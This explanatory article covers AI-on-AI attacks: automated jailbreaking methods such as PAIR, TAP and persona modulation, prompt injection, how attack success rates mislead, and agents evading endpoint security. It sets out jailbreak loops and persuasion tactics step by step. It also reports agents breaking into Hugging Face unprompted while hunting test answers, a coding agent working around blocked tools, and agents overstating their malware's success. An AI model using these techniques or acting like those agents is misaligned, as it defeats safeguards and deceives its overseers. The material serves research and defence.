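# AI systems attacking other AI systems: jailbreaking one model with another, and agents evading endpoint security tools

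## What counts as an AI system attacking another AI system?

One AI system can attack another in two main ways. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write messages that get a second language model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. Or an AI agent can evade a computer's security software, which now consists partly of machine-learning models, and then move on to other machines. An *agent* is a language model that acts over many steps using tools such as a command line or a web browser. A program repeatedly prompts the model, carries out the action it selects, and puts the result into the next prompt, according to the catalogue of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards institute.

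Chatbot research and network defence developed in different professions and share little vocabulary. Some of the terms also mean different things to different people.

### Why chat models refuse, and how they fail to

Developers first train a language model on an enormous body of text, so it can discuss nearly anything in that text, including how malicious software works. They then train it to follow instructions and decline certain requests. This second stage, *safety training*, gives the model a strong tendency to refuse those requests but doesn't guarantee that it will. The model learns from examples which requests to decline, so it may answer a request that looks unlike those examples.

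NIST gives two reasons why jailbreaks work. First, safety training is narrower than the training that gave the model its abilities. For example, a model may understand a question in a rare language even though its safety training contained hardly any refusals in that language. Second, developers train the same model both to be helpful and to refuse some requests, and an attacker can word a request so that the model helps instead of refusing. Kumari, in *Explained*, a November 2026 article in the newspaper Business Standard, adds that a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a prompt that fails once may work when repeated.

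A *jailbreak* is an input or conversation that gets a model to produce what its safety training should make it refuse. For example, a developer might train a homework helper to give children hints but never answers. A pupil asks for 17 times 23 and gets a hint. The pupil then asks for a short play in which a teacher reads out the answer sheet, and the model writes "391" into the teacher's lines. The refusal has failed in the same way as when the request is for malware, although this answer harms no one.

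Developers use other safeguards besides safety training. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs separate *classifiers* alongside its Fable 5 model. A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories, in this case requests to allow and requests to block. Anthropic also restricts who gets access and reviews activity afterwards. An attacker who wants a forbidden answer therefore has to get past more than one AI system. Anthropic set the classifiers to block some probably innocent requests that are close to dangerous ones. It made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models, accepting more false alarms in return for fewer misses.

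### Prompt injection

In a *prompt injection*, someone hides instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page or a file, and the instructions divert the model from its user's task. Suppose a cook asks an assistant to summarise a page of pancake recipes. The page's owner has added an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any AI reading the page to recommend the owner's maple syrup. The assistant follows it and recommends the syrup at the end of the summary.

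The main difference between a prompt injection and a jailbreak is that the user in a prompt injection has done nothing wrong. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a jailbreak as a user working against the model's designer and a prompt injection as an outsider working against the user. So jailbreaks mostly yield content that is dangerous to the public, while injections typically leak a particular person's data, delete their files or send emails in their name.

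Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and the data it processes as one stream of text. David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that current models enforce no security boundary between the two. A developer can ask the model to treat a web page only as data, but that request is part of the same stream of text.

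People use the terms "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" inconsistently. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) complained that people said "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking, and he criticized an earlier edition of NIST's catalogue, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, for classifying one as a type of the other. The 2025 edition defines a jailbreak by its purpose, which is to get around restrictions on a model's output. It uses "indirect prompt injection" for attacks in which an outsider hides instructions in text the model reads. An outsider can combine the two by putting a jailbreak in the hidden text.

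### Attackers, targets and judges

When one model jailbreaks another, the *attacker model* writes the attacks, the *target model* receives them, and a *judge*, which may be a model or a person, scores the result. NIST notes that this requires only query access to each model and no human to refine the attempts. Many attackers in recent experiments are *reasoning models*, which are language models trained to work through a problem in intermediate text before answering. *Red-teaming* is attacking a system with its owner's consent to find its weaknesses. In *automated red-teaming*, an AI carries out the attacks.

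Researchers usually report an *attack success rate*, the share of tested cases in which the attack works. This number is easy to misread because it depends on what they count as a case. For example, an attack that works on one try in ten has a rate of 10 per cent if every try is a case. If a case is instead twenty independent tries at the same request, and one success is enough, the same attack has a rate of 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. The rate also depends on the judge that decides whether an attack worked, since a lenient judge will accept a vague or wrong answer as a success. Readers need to know both the definition of a case and how lenient the judge was to interpret the 97 per cent that one widely cited experiment reported for reasoning models attacking other models.

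A success rate also doesn't measure how serious each success is. The homework helper's "391" would count as a full success. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, released a framework for rating jailbreaks that affect cybersecurity. According to Kumari, it scores what new capability a jailbreak unlocks, how broad that capability is, and how easily people can find and use the technique. How serious a jailbreak is also depends on what the model can access, since a jailbroken agent connected to company systems may act on a bad answer that a chatbot would only display.

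### What endpoint security software watches

An *endpoint* is a single computer on a network, such as a laptop or a server. The older way to protect one is to check each file against a list of known malicious files. This is quick and produces few false alarms, but it misses new malicious files, which criminals can easily make. Microsoft says most modern malware constantly mutates, with a new variant replacing each one that defenders identify. Often there is no malicious file. The Hacker News, a trade publication, cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that 82 per cent of detections in 2025 involved no malware. The intruders used valid passwords and trusted tools already on the machine.

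Security companies responded by watching how programs behave. *Endpoint detection and response*, or EDR, is software on each endpoint that records activity, raises alerts, and can block a program or cut the machine off from the network. In Microsoft's product, Defender, sensors on the device record running programs, file operations, network connections and changes to system settings. A cloud service then analyses the records from all the customer's machines together. Rapid7, another security vendor, explains that file matching checks whether a file is known to be malicious, while EDR evaluates whether activity looks suspicious or out of place. For example, a word processor that starts a command line, which then contacts an unfamiliar server, is worth an alert even though both programs are legitimate.

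The records matter most after an intruder has got in. The first computer an intruder reaches seldom holds the valuable data, so the next step is usually to collect passwords or keys on it and use them to log in elsewhere. Moving from one compromised machine to others on the same network is called *lateral movement*. A defender can infer little from a single login between two office computers, but can infer much more if the records also show that a strange program ran on the first computer a minute earlier.

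Much of Defender's antivirus component is AI. Microsoft lists sixteen detection engines, eight of which it names as machine-learning engines. Small models on the device classify a file within milliseconds. Larger models in the cloud analyze whole files or the sequence of actions a program has taken. Others analyze what a suspicious file does when Defender runs it in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment meant to keep the code from affecting anything else. Microsoft has hardened some of the models against adversaries, which suggests that its engineers expect people to attack the classifiers themselves.

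An agent that gets past a product like this is therefore attacking another AI, but only in part, because the remaining engines include rules that human experts wrote and scans of a computer's memory. An outsider who sees only that an attack went unnoticed generally cannot tell which engine missed it. Unlike a chatbot, the classifiers don't converse or follow instructions, so an attacker can't persuade them and has to change what the program looks like or what it does.

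### Who chose the attack, and where it happened

People order some attacks, and agents come up with others on their own while pursuing another goal. Sophos' *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection*, a June 2026 report from the security company, describes criminals who ordered AI agents to build malware, test it against endpoint products and revise it. People assigned the agents their roles and reviewed the work. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026 without being told to. They were looking for answers to a test. According to Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), they moved laterally once inside.

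"Chose" here means only that no human specified the step, and doesn't imply malice. The mildest examples are hardly attacks. *When AI agents look like attackers*, a Sophos analysis of a week of data from customers' computers in June 2026, describes a coding agent that tried to download a genuine Python installer. The endpoint software blocked the Windows tool the agent was using, because intruders often abuse it. The agent switched, unprompted, to a second tool that intruders also often abuse, and the software blocked that too. Sophos regards such switching as what separates a live intruder from a simple script. Yet the agent's task was harmless and, as far as the data show, the agent was only trying to finish it.

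The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Refusals and account bans can obstruct a criminal who needs a model's help. They do much less to stop an agent that works around a security control to finish a legitimate task, where it is more useful to limit what the agent can access and monitor what it does. The word "autonomous" tends to obscure whether an attack was ordered. In a typical jailbreak experiment, the attacker model devises every message without help, but it does so because a researcher told it to attack.

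It also matters where the evidence comes from. In a laboratory test, researchers run models through a fixed set of tasks and count the results. Others can repeat the test, but it usually leaves out most of what surrounds a real system, such as staff who might notice an attack. A staged simulation includes some of these surroundings. It may use a *cyber range*, a simulated network for practising or measuring attacks. The designers still decide how weak the network is and whether anyone defends it, and those decisions can determine the outcome. Real incidents involve systems whose owners did not consent. They are the only direct evidence of what happens outside tests and simulations, but they are also the worst documented. For instance, the criminals' agents reported that their malware got past endpoint products almost every time, but Sophos found that the test output did not necessarily support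 this. A test can also become a real incident, as the OpenAI test did when it reached Hugging Face's servers.

### The loop that both kinds of attack share

Attackers use the same basic procedure to jailbreak a chatbot and to evade endpoint software. They make an attempt, see how the defence responds, and revise. Nasr and colleagues break the chatbot version into four steps. The attacker proposes candidate prompts, scores what each one achieves, selects the promising ones and updates its approach before the next round. These steps describe malware development about as well, with a program or command in place of the prompt and an alert or block in place of the refusal.

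Much of an attack's success comes from revising it. Nasr and colleagues tested two defences against prompt injection on AgentDojo, a set of tasks in which agents read untrustworthy material. One defence marks the text that the model should trust. The other repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model does not lose track of it. Against the benchmark's fixed attacks, success rates were as low as 1 per cent. When the researchers kept the defences the same but used a search procedure to adapt the attacks to each one, the rate rose above 95 per cent for both.

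A human can also propose the attacks in this loop. The same researchers ran a competition in which more than 500 people attacked the defences by hand, and observed that skilled humans still routinely outdid automated methods. That was in October 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. The most obvious effect of using an AI attacker is that each further attempt takes less human effort.

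A failed attempt has different consequences in the two settings. An attacker can often learn from a chatbot's refusal what went wrong, then open a new conversation immediately. On a live network, a failure may bring an analyst to the machine, and some detection rules record activity without blocking it, so an intruder may not know that the attempt failed. In both settings, it helps to rehearse privately first. An attacker targeting a chatbot can practice on an *open-weight model*, one whose developer has published its parameters so that anyone can run or alter it. NIST notes that attacks researchers develop on such models can carry over to closed commercial ones. An attacker targeting endpoint software can install the product on their own machine. The criminals in the Sophos case had one virtual computer running Sophos' product, another running CrowdStrike's, and a third with no EDR for comparison.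 Sophos discovered the operation because its software raised alerts about the files in a test folder.

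## How does one language model jailbreak another?

A tester can automate the loop of attempt, response and revision using three language models and a short program that passes text between them. Suppose a theatre puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about a new murder mystery, and trains it to refuse to name the murderer. To check whether the chatbot can be made to reveal the name, a tester gives an attacker model the goal of getting it and gives a judge model the correct answer, the gardener.

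### One attack, round by round

The attacker model starts with a *system prompt*, standing instructions that come before any conversation. The prompt states the goal, describes the job and gives a few example approaches.

In the first round, the attacker writes a message posing as a theatre critic on deadline and asks who did it. The chatbot replies that it doesn't give away endings. The judge scores this exchange 1 out of 10, and the program adds the message, the reply and the score to the attacker's conversation.

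In the second round, the attacker writes a short note on what to change, then a new message posing as an understudy who has lost the last page of the script. The chatbot still doesn't name the culprit but mentions that it is someone the family trusted, and the judge scores this reply a 4.

In the third round, the attacker writes a note suggesting a question about the last scene that appears to be about something else. It then sends a message requesting a list of the props in that scene, sorted by character. The chatbot's list includes a pair of handcuffs for the gardener. The judge scores the list 10, and the program saves the message and stops.

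These rounds follow a method called PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), which *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) tested on seven models. The attacker sees the full record of earlier rounds, but the target receives each message as the start of a new conversation. So in round three, the theatre's chatbot has no sign that the same tester has already failed twice. The notes and examples both help the attacker. In one comparison, PAIR succeeded on 93 per cent of requests with both, 87 per cent without the notes and 76 per cent without the examples.

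The judge can mistake a failed attempt for a jailbreak or miss a real one. Chao and colleagues compared six automated judges with the majority view of three human experts on 100 exchanges. GPT-4 agreed with the humans most often, 88 per cent of the time, but it counted as jailbreaks 16 per cent of the exchanges that they considered failures. The researchers chose Llama Guard, an open-weight classifier, because they preferred undercounting jailbreaks to counting harmless answers. It wrongly counted only 7 per cent of the failures but missed 47 per cent of the real jailbreaks, so their reported success rates may be too low.

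### The early methods, 2022 to 2023

Researchers were using one model to test another before ChatGPT was released. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used DeepMind's Gopher model to write half a million questions for a chatbot built on the same model. A smaller classifier marked 18,444 of the chatbot's replies (3.7 per cent) as offensive.

Perez and colleagues searched for any bad reply, rather than a particular forbidden answer. Their chatbot was also a plain text-predicting model steered by a hand-written prompt, so there was little safety training to overcome. In the basic version, the question-writing model got no feedback. When the researchers trained it by reinforcement learning to draw out offensive replies, the rate of such replies rose above 40 per cent. But 78 per cent of the questions then contained the word "invisible", as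 in asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible, so most of them exploited the same weakness. The researchers recommended the method as a complement to manual testing, because the classifier would miss some failures and the question-writing model would never elicit others.

Three methods aimed at specific forbidden answers appeared between October and December 2023. One was *persona modulation*, where the attacker gets the target to play a character who would plausibly comply. The theatre's chatbot might play a gossipy stagehand. In *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*, Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 invent the characters and write the prompts. For each of 43 kinds of forbidden content, it produced five characters with three prompts each, and the researchers sampled three answers per prompt. GPT-4 was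 also the main target. The share of its answers that a classifier marked as harmful rose from 0.23 to 42.5 per cent. With the same prompts, the share was 61.0 per cent for Claude 2 and 35.9 per cent for Vicuna, an open-weight model. Each answer counted as a separate case, so repeated tries did not inflate these rates. The classifier missed about a third of the harmful answers.

Shah and colleagues also reported a speed-up of as much as 25-fold for a version of the attack in which a person edits the model's work at each stage. They estimated that a successful attack took one to four hours by hand and 10 to 30 minutes with this help. The 25-fold figure is roughly the ratio of the longest manual time to the shortest assisted time. The speed-up is sixfold when comparing the shortest times and eightfold when comparing the longest. The 25-fold figure does not apply to the fully automatic version,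 which took seconds but worked less often.

In persona modulation, the attacking model wrote its prompts without seeing the target's replies. PAIR gave the attacker those replies. In the main experiment, the open-weight model Mixtral tried to get each target to comply with 100 forbidden requests, sending up to 90 messages per request. PAIR succeeded on 88 per cent of the requests against Vicuna, 73 per cent against Gemini Pro and 48 per cent against GPT-4, but only 4 per cent against Llama 2 and none against Claude 2. Chao and colleagues attributed the last two results to those models' more extensive safety training.

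PAIR also needed few queries: a successful attack on GPT-4 took about 24 messages on average. An earlier method called GCG, which searches for strings of characters that stop a model from refusing, needed about 256,000 queries per request and access to the target's parameters. PAIR's messages were ordinary readable text, which is harder to filter out than gibberish.

In PAIR, the attacker model works in a single sequence, revising each message to produce the next. Jailbreaks were most likely in the first or second round, and after about 50 rounds the attacker tended to get stuck repeating itself. Chao and colleagues therefore ran 30 separate sequences of three rounds each.

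TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) replaced the separate lines with a branching search. In *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023), the attacker wrote four variations of each message in every round. Before the target saw them, a second model discarded any that had drifted from the goal, such as a question to the theatre about ticket prices. The remaining messages went to the target, the second model scored the replies, and the ten best attempts went on to the next round. The search stopped at the first success or after ten rounds.

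Mehrotra and colleagues ran TAP and PAIR on the same 50 requests, with GPT-4 as the judge. Each cell below gives the share of requests that succeeded and the average number of messages sent to the target.

| Target | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 60% (39.6) | 90% (28.8) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 44% (47.1) | 84% (22.5) |
| GPT-4o | 78% (40.3) | 94% (16.2) |
| Gemini Pro | 81% (11.3) | 96% (12.4) |
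| Claude 3 Opus | 24% (55.0) | 60% (116.2) |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% (60.0) | 4% (66.4) |

The target models are several generations old, so the comparison between methods is more useful now than the success rates. Branching mattered most to TAP's success rate. Without it, the rate against GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84 to 48 per cent, even though the researchers repeated the weaker version up to 40 times per request. Removing the filter for off-topic messages reduced success only to 72 per cent, but more than doubled the average number of messages. The filter helped partly because one off-topic message made the next more likely to be off-topic.

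### Rewriting one message or steering a conversation

PAIR and TAP both look for a single message that works. An attacker can instead keep one conversation going, so that the target's earlier answers become part of the attack. At the theatre, it might ask which characters visit the greenhouse, then who has a key to it, then how the last scene is lit, and finally who is wearing the handcuffs. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) explain in *MT-JailBench* that each message may look innocent, while the accumulated conversation makes a refusal less likely. Many safeguards work best when the harmful intent is explicit in one message.

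The benefit of the conversation itself is less clear. *M2S* (2025) cites earlier work in which people used conversations to succeed on over 70 per cent of the requests in HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. Automated single-message attacks on strong defences had success rates below 10 per cent. But the attackers differed as well as the format, since skilled people held the conversations and programs produced the single messages. *David vs. Goliath* (2026) compared the two formats more directly, using an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. Its success rate during training peaked at 73.1 per cent with single messages and 77.4 per cent with conversations of up to three turns. The successful messages were short in both cases. Three turns leave little room for gradual steering, though, so longer conversations might still have a larger advantage.

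The conversational methods are also hard to compare, because their inventors allowed different numbers of tries and used different judges. Zhang and colleagues reran five of them on 159 HarmBench requests, first with each method's own settings and up to 50 exchanges per request. They then cut the limit to ten exchanges, restricted retries and counted an attack as successful only if three judges agreed.

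Under the stricter rules, the success rate of a method called Chain of Attack against OpenAI's GPT-5 fell from 81.1 per cent to 11.3 per cent. The rate for Crescendo, which escalates gradually from harmless questions, fell only from 24.1 to 18.3 per cent. Chain of Attack looked more than three times as effective as Crescendo in the original figures, but it did worse when both were tested under the same conditions. The highest rate against GPT-5 under these rules was 25.2 per cent, for X-Teaming. Crescendo did far better against the older GPT-4o, at 67.3 per cent.

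How a method writes its next message explained more of the differences in performance than its rules for retrying or restarting. Crescendo and X-Teaming write each message after seeing the target's latest reply, while the other three plan their messages in advance. Zhang and colleagues suggest this may be why the two did best. They then combined Crescendo's message writing with X-Teaming's rules for revising and restarting, and the combined method beat both originals on 19 of 21 targets.

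### When the attacker refuses

Safety training also makes many models refuse to write jailbreaks, which limits which models can serve as attackers. When Chao and colleagues tried three attackers against Vicuna, GPT-3.5 had the lowest success rate, at 69 per cent, behind the open-weight Mixtral (88 per cent) and Vicuna itself (78 per cent). They suspected that this was partly because of GPT-3.5's safety training and partly because it had more trouble with the required output format. *ATTCK-R* (October 2026) reports that most models trained to follow instructions still refuse to write attacks, even when researchers describe the task as red-teaming, and that the attacks they do complete are usually weak.

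Researchers could avoid refusals by using open-weight or private models without strong safety training, but these were usually less capable than the best commercial ones. In *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak*, Kritz, Robinson and colleagues (2025) jailbroke a commercial model so that it would agree to attack others, then put it into the loop as the attacker. An experienced human red-teamer at Scale AI wrote an opening conversation arguing that the work would benefit safety, and added general advice on jailbreaking. The program placed this text before every attack and sent another prepared message if the model began refusing again.

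The red-teamer developed the conversation on one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and it worked unchanged on ten of the twelve other models tested. Of the other two, an earlier version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept going back to refusing, and DeepSeek-R1 misread the task as a request to produce the harmful content itself and refused.

Each attack ran in cycles. The attacker planned an approach, held a multi-turn conversation with the target and received a judge's report, then planned again with access to all its earlier failed attempts. At first it chose its own strategies. If ten cycles failed, the program gave it up to eight strategies written by human red-teamers, one at a time, with up to ten cycles for each.

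Claude 3.7 Sonnet jailbroke GPT-4o on 97.5 per cent of 200 HarmBench requests, about the same rate as expert human red-teamers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was harder to jailbreak, and the best attacker against it, OpenAI's o3, succeeded on 60.5 per cent of requests, a lower rate than the best existing attack methods achieved. Both figures include successes that came only after the attacker received human strategies, which helped more against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In later tests, reasoning models had to attack without human help.

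The method also reveals a gap in safety training. A developer may train a model to refuse dangerous questions more firmly than it refuses requests to help with jailbreaking. A user can then get a dangerous answer indirectly, by persuading the model to attack a second copy of itself. Kritz and colleagues tested this on 50 requests and found that newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were generally more vulnerable to this attack than those of a year earlier. A higher success rate could come from a better attacker or a weaker target, and the two are hard to separate when a model attacks a copy of itself.

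### How repeated tries add up

Most of these rates count a request as a success if any one of many tries works. The 97.5 per cent, for example, allowed up to 90 cycles per request. If each try has the same chance p of working, and the tries are independent, the chance of *success within N tries* is:

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Suppose p, the chance that a single try succeeds, is 5 per cent. The chance that 25 tries all fail is 0.95²⁵, or about 28 per cent, so the chance of at least one success is about 72 per cent. It is 40 per cent with 10 tries and 92 per cent with 50. If the target's answers vary, even an unskilled attacker can reach a high success rate with enough tries.

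Unequal numbers of tries have misled researchers who compared attacks. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a study that reported success rates of 89 per cent for a new method and 31 per cent for GCG against a Llama 2 model. The new method's result used the best of 392 answers to each request, while GCG's used a single answer. A request with a 1 per cent chance of success on each try has about a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries.

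Chouldechova and colleagues also took 160 supposedly harmful requests from another study and sent each one to a Llama 2 model 50 times without a jailbreak. They set the model to vary its answers as much as possible. The judge accepted at least one answer for 83 per cent of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the original study scored 88 per cent, also with about 50 tries. The two experiments used different judges, and some of the requests were harmless (one asked for tips on adult dating apps). Still, an attack that takes 50 tries should count as effective only if it beats sending the plain request 50 times.

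Real tries aren't independent, so the 72 per cent can be too high or too low. One reason is that requests differ. If half of them have a 10 per cent chance per try and the other half never work, the average is still 5 per cent, but 25 tries will succeed on only about 46 per cent of all requests. Chouldechova and colleagues found such variation in practice. Raising the randomness of a model's answers mostly left the average success per try unchanged, but it gave more requests a small chance of working, so success within many tries rose.

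Attempts at the same request also tend to be similar. Mehrotra and colleagues found that PAIR's separate lines of attack often began with nearly identical strategies, probably because the attacker started each one from the same text. If 25 messages contain only five different ideas, and the target always responds to each idea in the same way, a 5 per cent chance of success per idea gives a 23 per cent chance overall. TAP's branching reduces this repetition, which may explain part of its advantage.

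An attacker's success rate can rise as it learns from the target's responses. In the experiments by Kritz and colleagues, no attacker found a useful attack in the first cycle, before it had seen the target respond. Attackers succeeded in later cycles, and reasoning models improved fastest. Assuming the first cycle's success rate for every cycle would have predicted almost no jailbreaks. On a commercial service, however, 25 attempts at the same forbidden request might lead the company to suspend the account.

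The judge's mistakes also accumulate. Suppose a judge wrongly marks 1 per cent of failed attempts as successes, independently each time, and the program stops at the first apparent success. After 25 tries, it will record a jailbreak on about 22 per cent of requests even if no attempt worked. The attacker is a particularly poor judge. Kritz and colleagues at first let their attackers score themselves, but checked the claimed successes and found that many were false. They switched to GPT-4o as the judge during the attack, then had o3 recheck every success using instructions that no attacker had seen.

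## How well do reasoning models jailbreak other models unaided?

In PAIR, TAP and the experiments by Kritz and colleagues, a program helped the attacker by passing on a judge's scores, discarding weak messages or supplying human strategies when the attacker got stuck. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026), in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, removed nearly all of this help. They gave each attacker one set of instructions, connected it to a target and let the two models talk. Their paper, published in *Nature Communications*, is the source of the widely cited 97 per cent success rate, but that figure is not the percentage of attacks that worked.

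### The experiment

The attackers were four reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, xAI's Grok 3 Mini and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B. The nine targets were GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 30B. Each attacker tried to get each target to fulfil 70 harmful requests, ten in each of seven categories, including cybercrime, poison and weapons. The researchers generated the requests with Grok 3 and checked them by hand.

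The researchers put the request in the attacker's system prompt as its goal, and the target never received the request itself. Every conversation opened with "Hi!", the target answered, and the attacker then had ten turns. Unlike in PAIR, the target could see the whole conversation so far. The attacker could plan its next move in intermediate text hidden from the target.

The preprint of Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) includes a conversation in which Grok 3 Mini tried to get lock-picking instructions from GPT-4o. Grok 3 Mini began with praise and a question about how common types of lock differ. It then asked about their theoretical weaknesses and an imagined classroom demonstration, and kept asking for more detail about the demonstration. GPT-4o gave step-by-step instructions while still describing its answers as theoretical.

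Three models (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3) judged all 25,200 replies on a scale from 0 to 5, where 5 meant detailed guidance that a layperson could follow. The paper reports the judges' average score, so a reply got a 5 only if all three gave it a 5. This test was fairly strict. Rescoring outputs from Gemini 2.5 Flash on the scale used for X-Teaming raised the share with the top score from 3.1 to 5.7 per cent. The researchers also scored 100 replies themselves, and their averages closely matched the judges'. They could not confirm that all the answers were accurate, though, so some of the top-scoring instructions may not work.

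The attackers were unaided only in that no human helped during a conversation. Their instructions suggested eight persuasive techniques, advised them to escalate gradually and explained how to handle refusals. The researchers had refined these instructions through extensive pretesting. An attacker given only a brief order to jailbreak the target did not appear able to succeed. Most of the techniques the attackers used were among the eight suggested. Flattery or rapport-building appeared in 85 per cent of their messages, an educational or research setting in 69 per cent and a hypothetical scenario in 66 per cent.

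The experiment shows that these models can carry out a human's plan of attack and adapt it as they go, but it gives much less evidence that they can devise one. This also weakens the paper's claim that jailbreaking is now accessible to non-experts, since a non-expert would need a prompt that took experts some effort to write. But once someone has written such a prompt, many others can use it.

### What the 97 per cent counts

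Of the 70 requests, 68 (97.14 per cent) drew the top score of 5 at least once. Attackers tried each request in 36 conversations, one for every combination of attacker and target, and a single 5 among the resulting 360 replies was enough. Chouldechova and colleagues consider the term "attack success rate" misleading because it suggests the share of attacks that worked, while researchers usually report the share of goals that an attacker reached at least once.

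An attack that fails most of the time can still produce a figure like this. If each of the 36 conversations independently had a 9.4 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − (1 − 0.094)³⁶, or about 97 per cent.

The rates for individual models pool results in the same way. DeepSeek-R1's rate of 90 per cent is the share of the 70 requests for which it got a 5 from at least one of its nine targets, not the share of its 630 conversations that succeeded. This follows from the preprint's 95 per cent confidence interval of 81 to 95 per cent, which is the interval for 63 successes among 70 requests. Counting the 630 conversations separately would have given an interval of about 87 to 92 per cent. A target's rate likewise counts a 5 obtained by any of the four attackers.

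What share of the 2,520 conversations succeeded? The preprint shows results for the 36 pairs only as charts, but the rates for individual models set limits:

- **At least 10 per cent.** The paper gives rates for seven of the nine targets. Adding up the requests on which each of these seven gave a top-scoring answer makes 255. Each of those needed at least one successful conversation.
- **At most 47 per cent.** An attacker can't have beaten a target on more requests than either model's own total. Adding up this limit for every pair, and allowing the highest possible value for the two targets without rates, gives 1,172 conversations.

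This range is wide, and even its upper end is less than half of the headline figure. But the success rates count only top scores, which leaves out many replies that were nearly as bad. A conversation that two judges scored 5 and the third scored 4 would count as a failure. The preprint's charts show the highest score in each conversation, averaged over the 70 requests. For the three stronger attackers, this average was often above 4.5 against GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.

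Individual replies got the top score much less often. Among the seven categories, the rate was highest for cybercrime, at 7.9 per cent, and lowest for drugs, at 2.3 per cent. These rates are low partly because the attacks were meant to start with harmless questions.

### How the attackers and targets differed

Each attacker had 6,300 turns across its conversations. The table shows the share of requests for which the attacker got a top-scoring reply from at least one target, the average score of all the replies it received, and how many were refusals.

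| Attacker | Requests with a top score | Average score | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | 1.85 | 1,236 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 87% | 2.19 | 1,014 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | 1.70 | 801 |
| Qwen3 235B | 13% | 0.55 | 2,003 |

DeepSeek-R1 reached the top score on the most requests, but Grok 3 Mini had a higher average because it kept seeking harmful information after a success. It asked for deeper explanations and practical applications, so its scores stayed high or kept rising. DeepSeek-R1 usually stopped seeking harmful information once it had succeeded. Sometimes it recognized that the target had produced something dangerous and withdrew, citing ethical or safety concerns, and sometimes it just summarized the target's answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash often thanked the target and asked nothing more.

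Qwen3 failed mostly because it often explained its strategy to the target or listed the questions it was going to ask, despite instructions not to, and the target then refused. It also confused its role and tried to prevent a jailbreak instead of causing one. Neither problem has much to do with persuasive skill, so a version of Qwen3 that followed its instructions more reliably might have been much more successful.

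The targets differed even more than the attackers. DeepSeek-V3 gave a top-scoring answer to 90 per cent of the requests, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 30B to 71 per cent each, GPT-4o to 61 per cent, o4-mini to 34 per cent and Llama 3.1 70B to 33 per cent. Claude 4 Sonnet did so for two of the 70 requests, or 3 per cent. Claude refused in about half of its replies, compared with 4 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.

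The headline figure depends heavily on the weakest target. DeepSeek-V3 accounts for 63 of the 68 successful requests, and the other eight targets added five. The same attackers would have had a success rate of 3 per cent if Claude 4 Sonnet had been the only target.

### Is reasoning what made the attacks work?

In one of two control experiments, the researchers sent the 70 requests directly to each target. The average score across the targets was below 0.5, and even DeepSeek-V3 gave a top-scoring answer to only three requests. So the conversations got answers that a plain request did not. It is unclear how much of the difference came from persuasion, because each target answered a direct request once but gave 40 replies per request in the main experiment.

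Claude 4 Sonnet had the third-highest average score in this control, at 0.46, although it was by far the most resistant target in conversation. A developer who tested only plain requests would have ranked the nine models quite differently.

The other control used DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, as the attacker. The researchers picked it because its weak safety training made it unlikely to refuse, and they gave it the same instructions as the other attackers. Only four of the 900 replies it drew got the top score. The researchers concluded that advanced reasoning is "indeed essential" for high success rates.

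That conclusion is too strong, in part because the control result counts replies, while the headline figure counts requests that drew at least one top-scoring reply. At ten turns with each of nine targets, the control's 900 replies came from ten requests. Between one and four of those requests produced the four top-scoring replies, so the control's rate by the headline measure was between 10 and 40 per cent. That is still well below DeepSeek-R1's 90 per cent, but the gap is much smaller than comparing 97 per cent with four in 900 suggests.

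The results for Qwen3 also count against it. Qwen3 is a reasoning model, yet the replies it drew scored 0.55 on average, compared with 0.89 for the non-reasoning attacker. The averages come from different sets of requests, so the exact difference means little. But reasoning was evidently not sufficient, and one non-reasoning attacker is too few to show that it was necessary.

The best evidence for the researchers' view is the comparison between DeepSeek's R1 and V3. DeepSeek built both from the same base model, and R1's average score was about twice as high. But DeepSeek then trained them differently, so they differ in more than reasoning. A cleaner test would compare one model with reasoning on and off, which Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 both allow.

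Other evidence suggests that reasoning helps attackers but that they can partly do without it. Kritz and colleagues also found that reasoning models were stronger attackers, but non-reasoning models did well too once they had strategies from experienced human red-teamers. Hagendorff and colleagues' instructions also contained strategies, yet DeepSeek-V3 still did badly. One possible reason is that Kritz and colleagues' attackers received a judge's report after each failure and could try again, while DeepSeek-V3 had ten turns and no feedback except the target's replies. General capability might also explain much of the difference between attackers, since better models are usually better at both reasoning and following long instructions.

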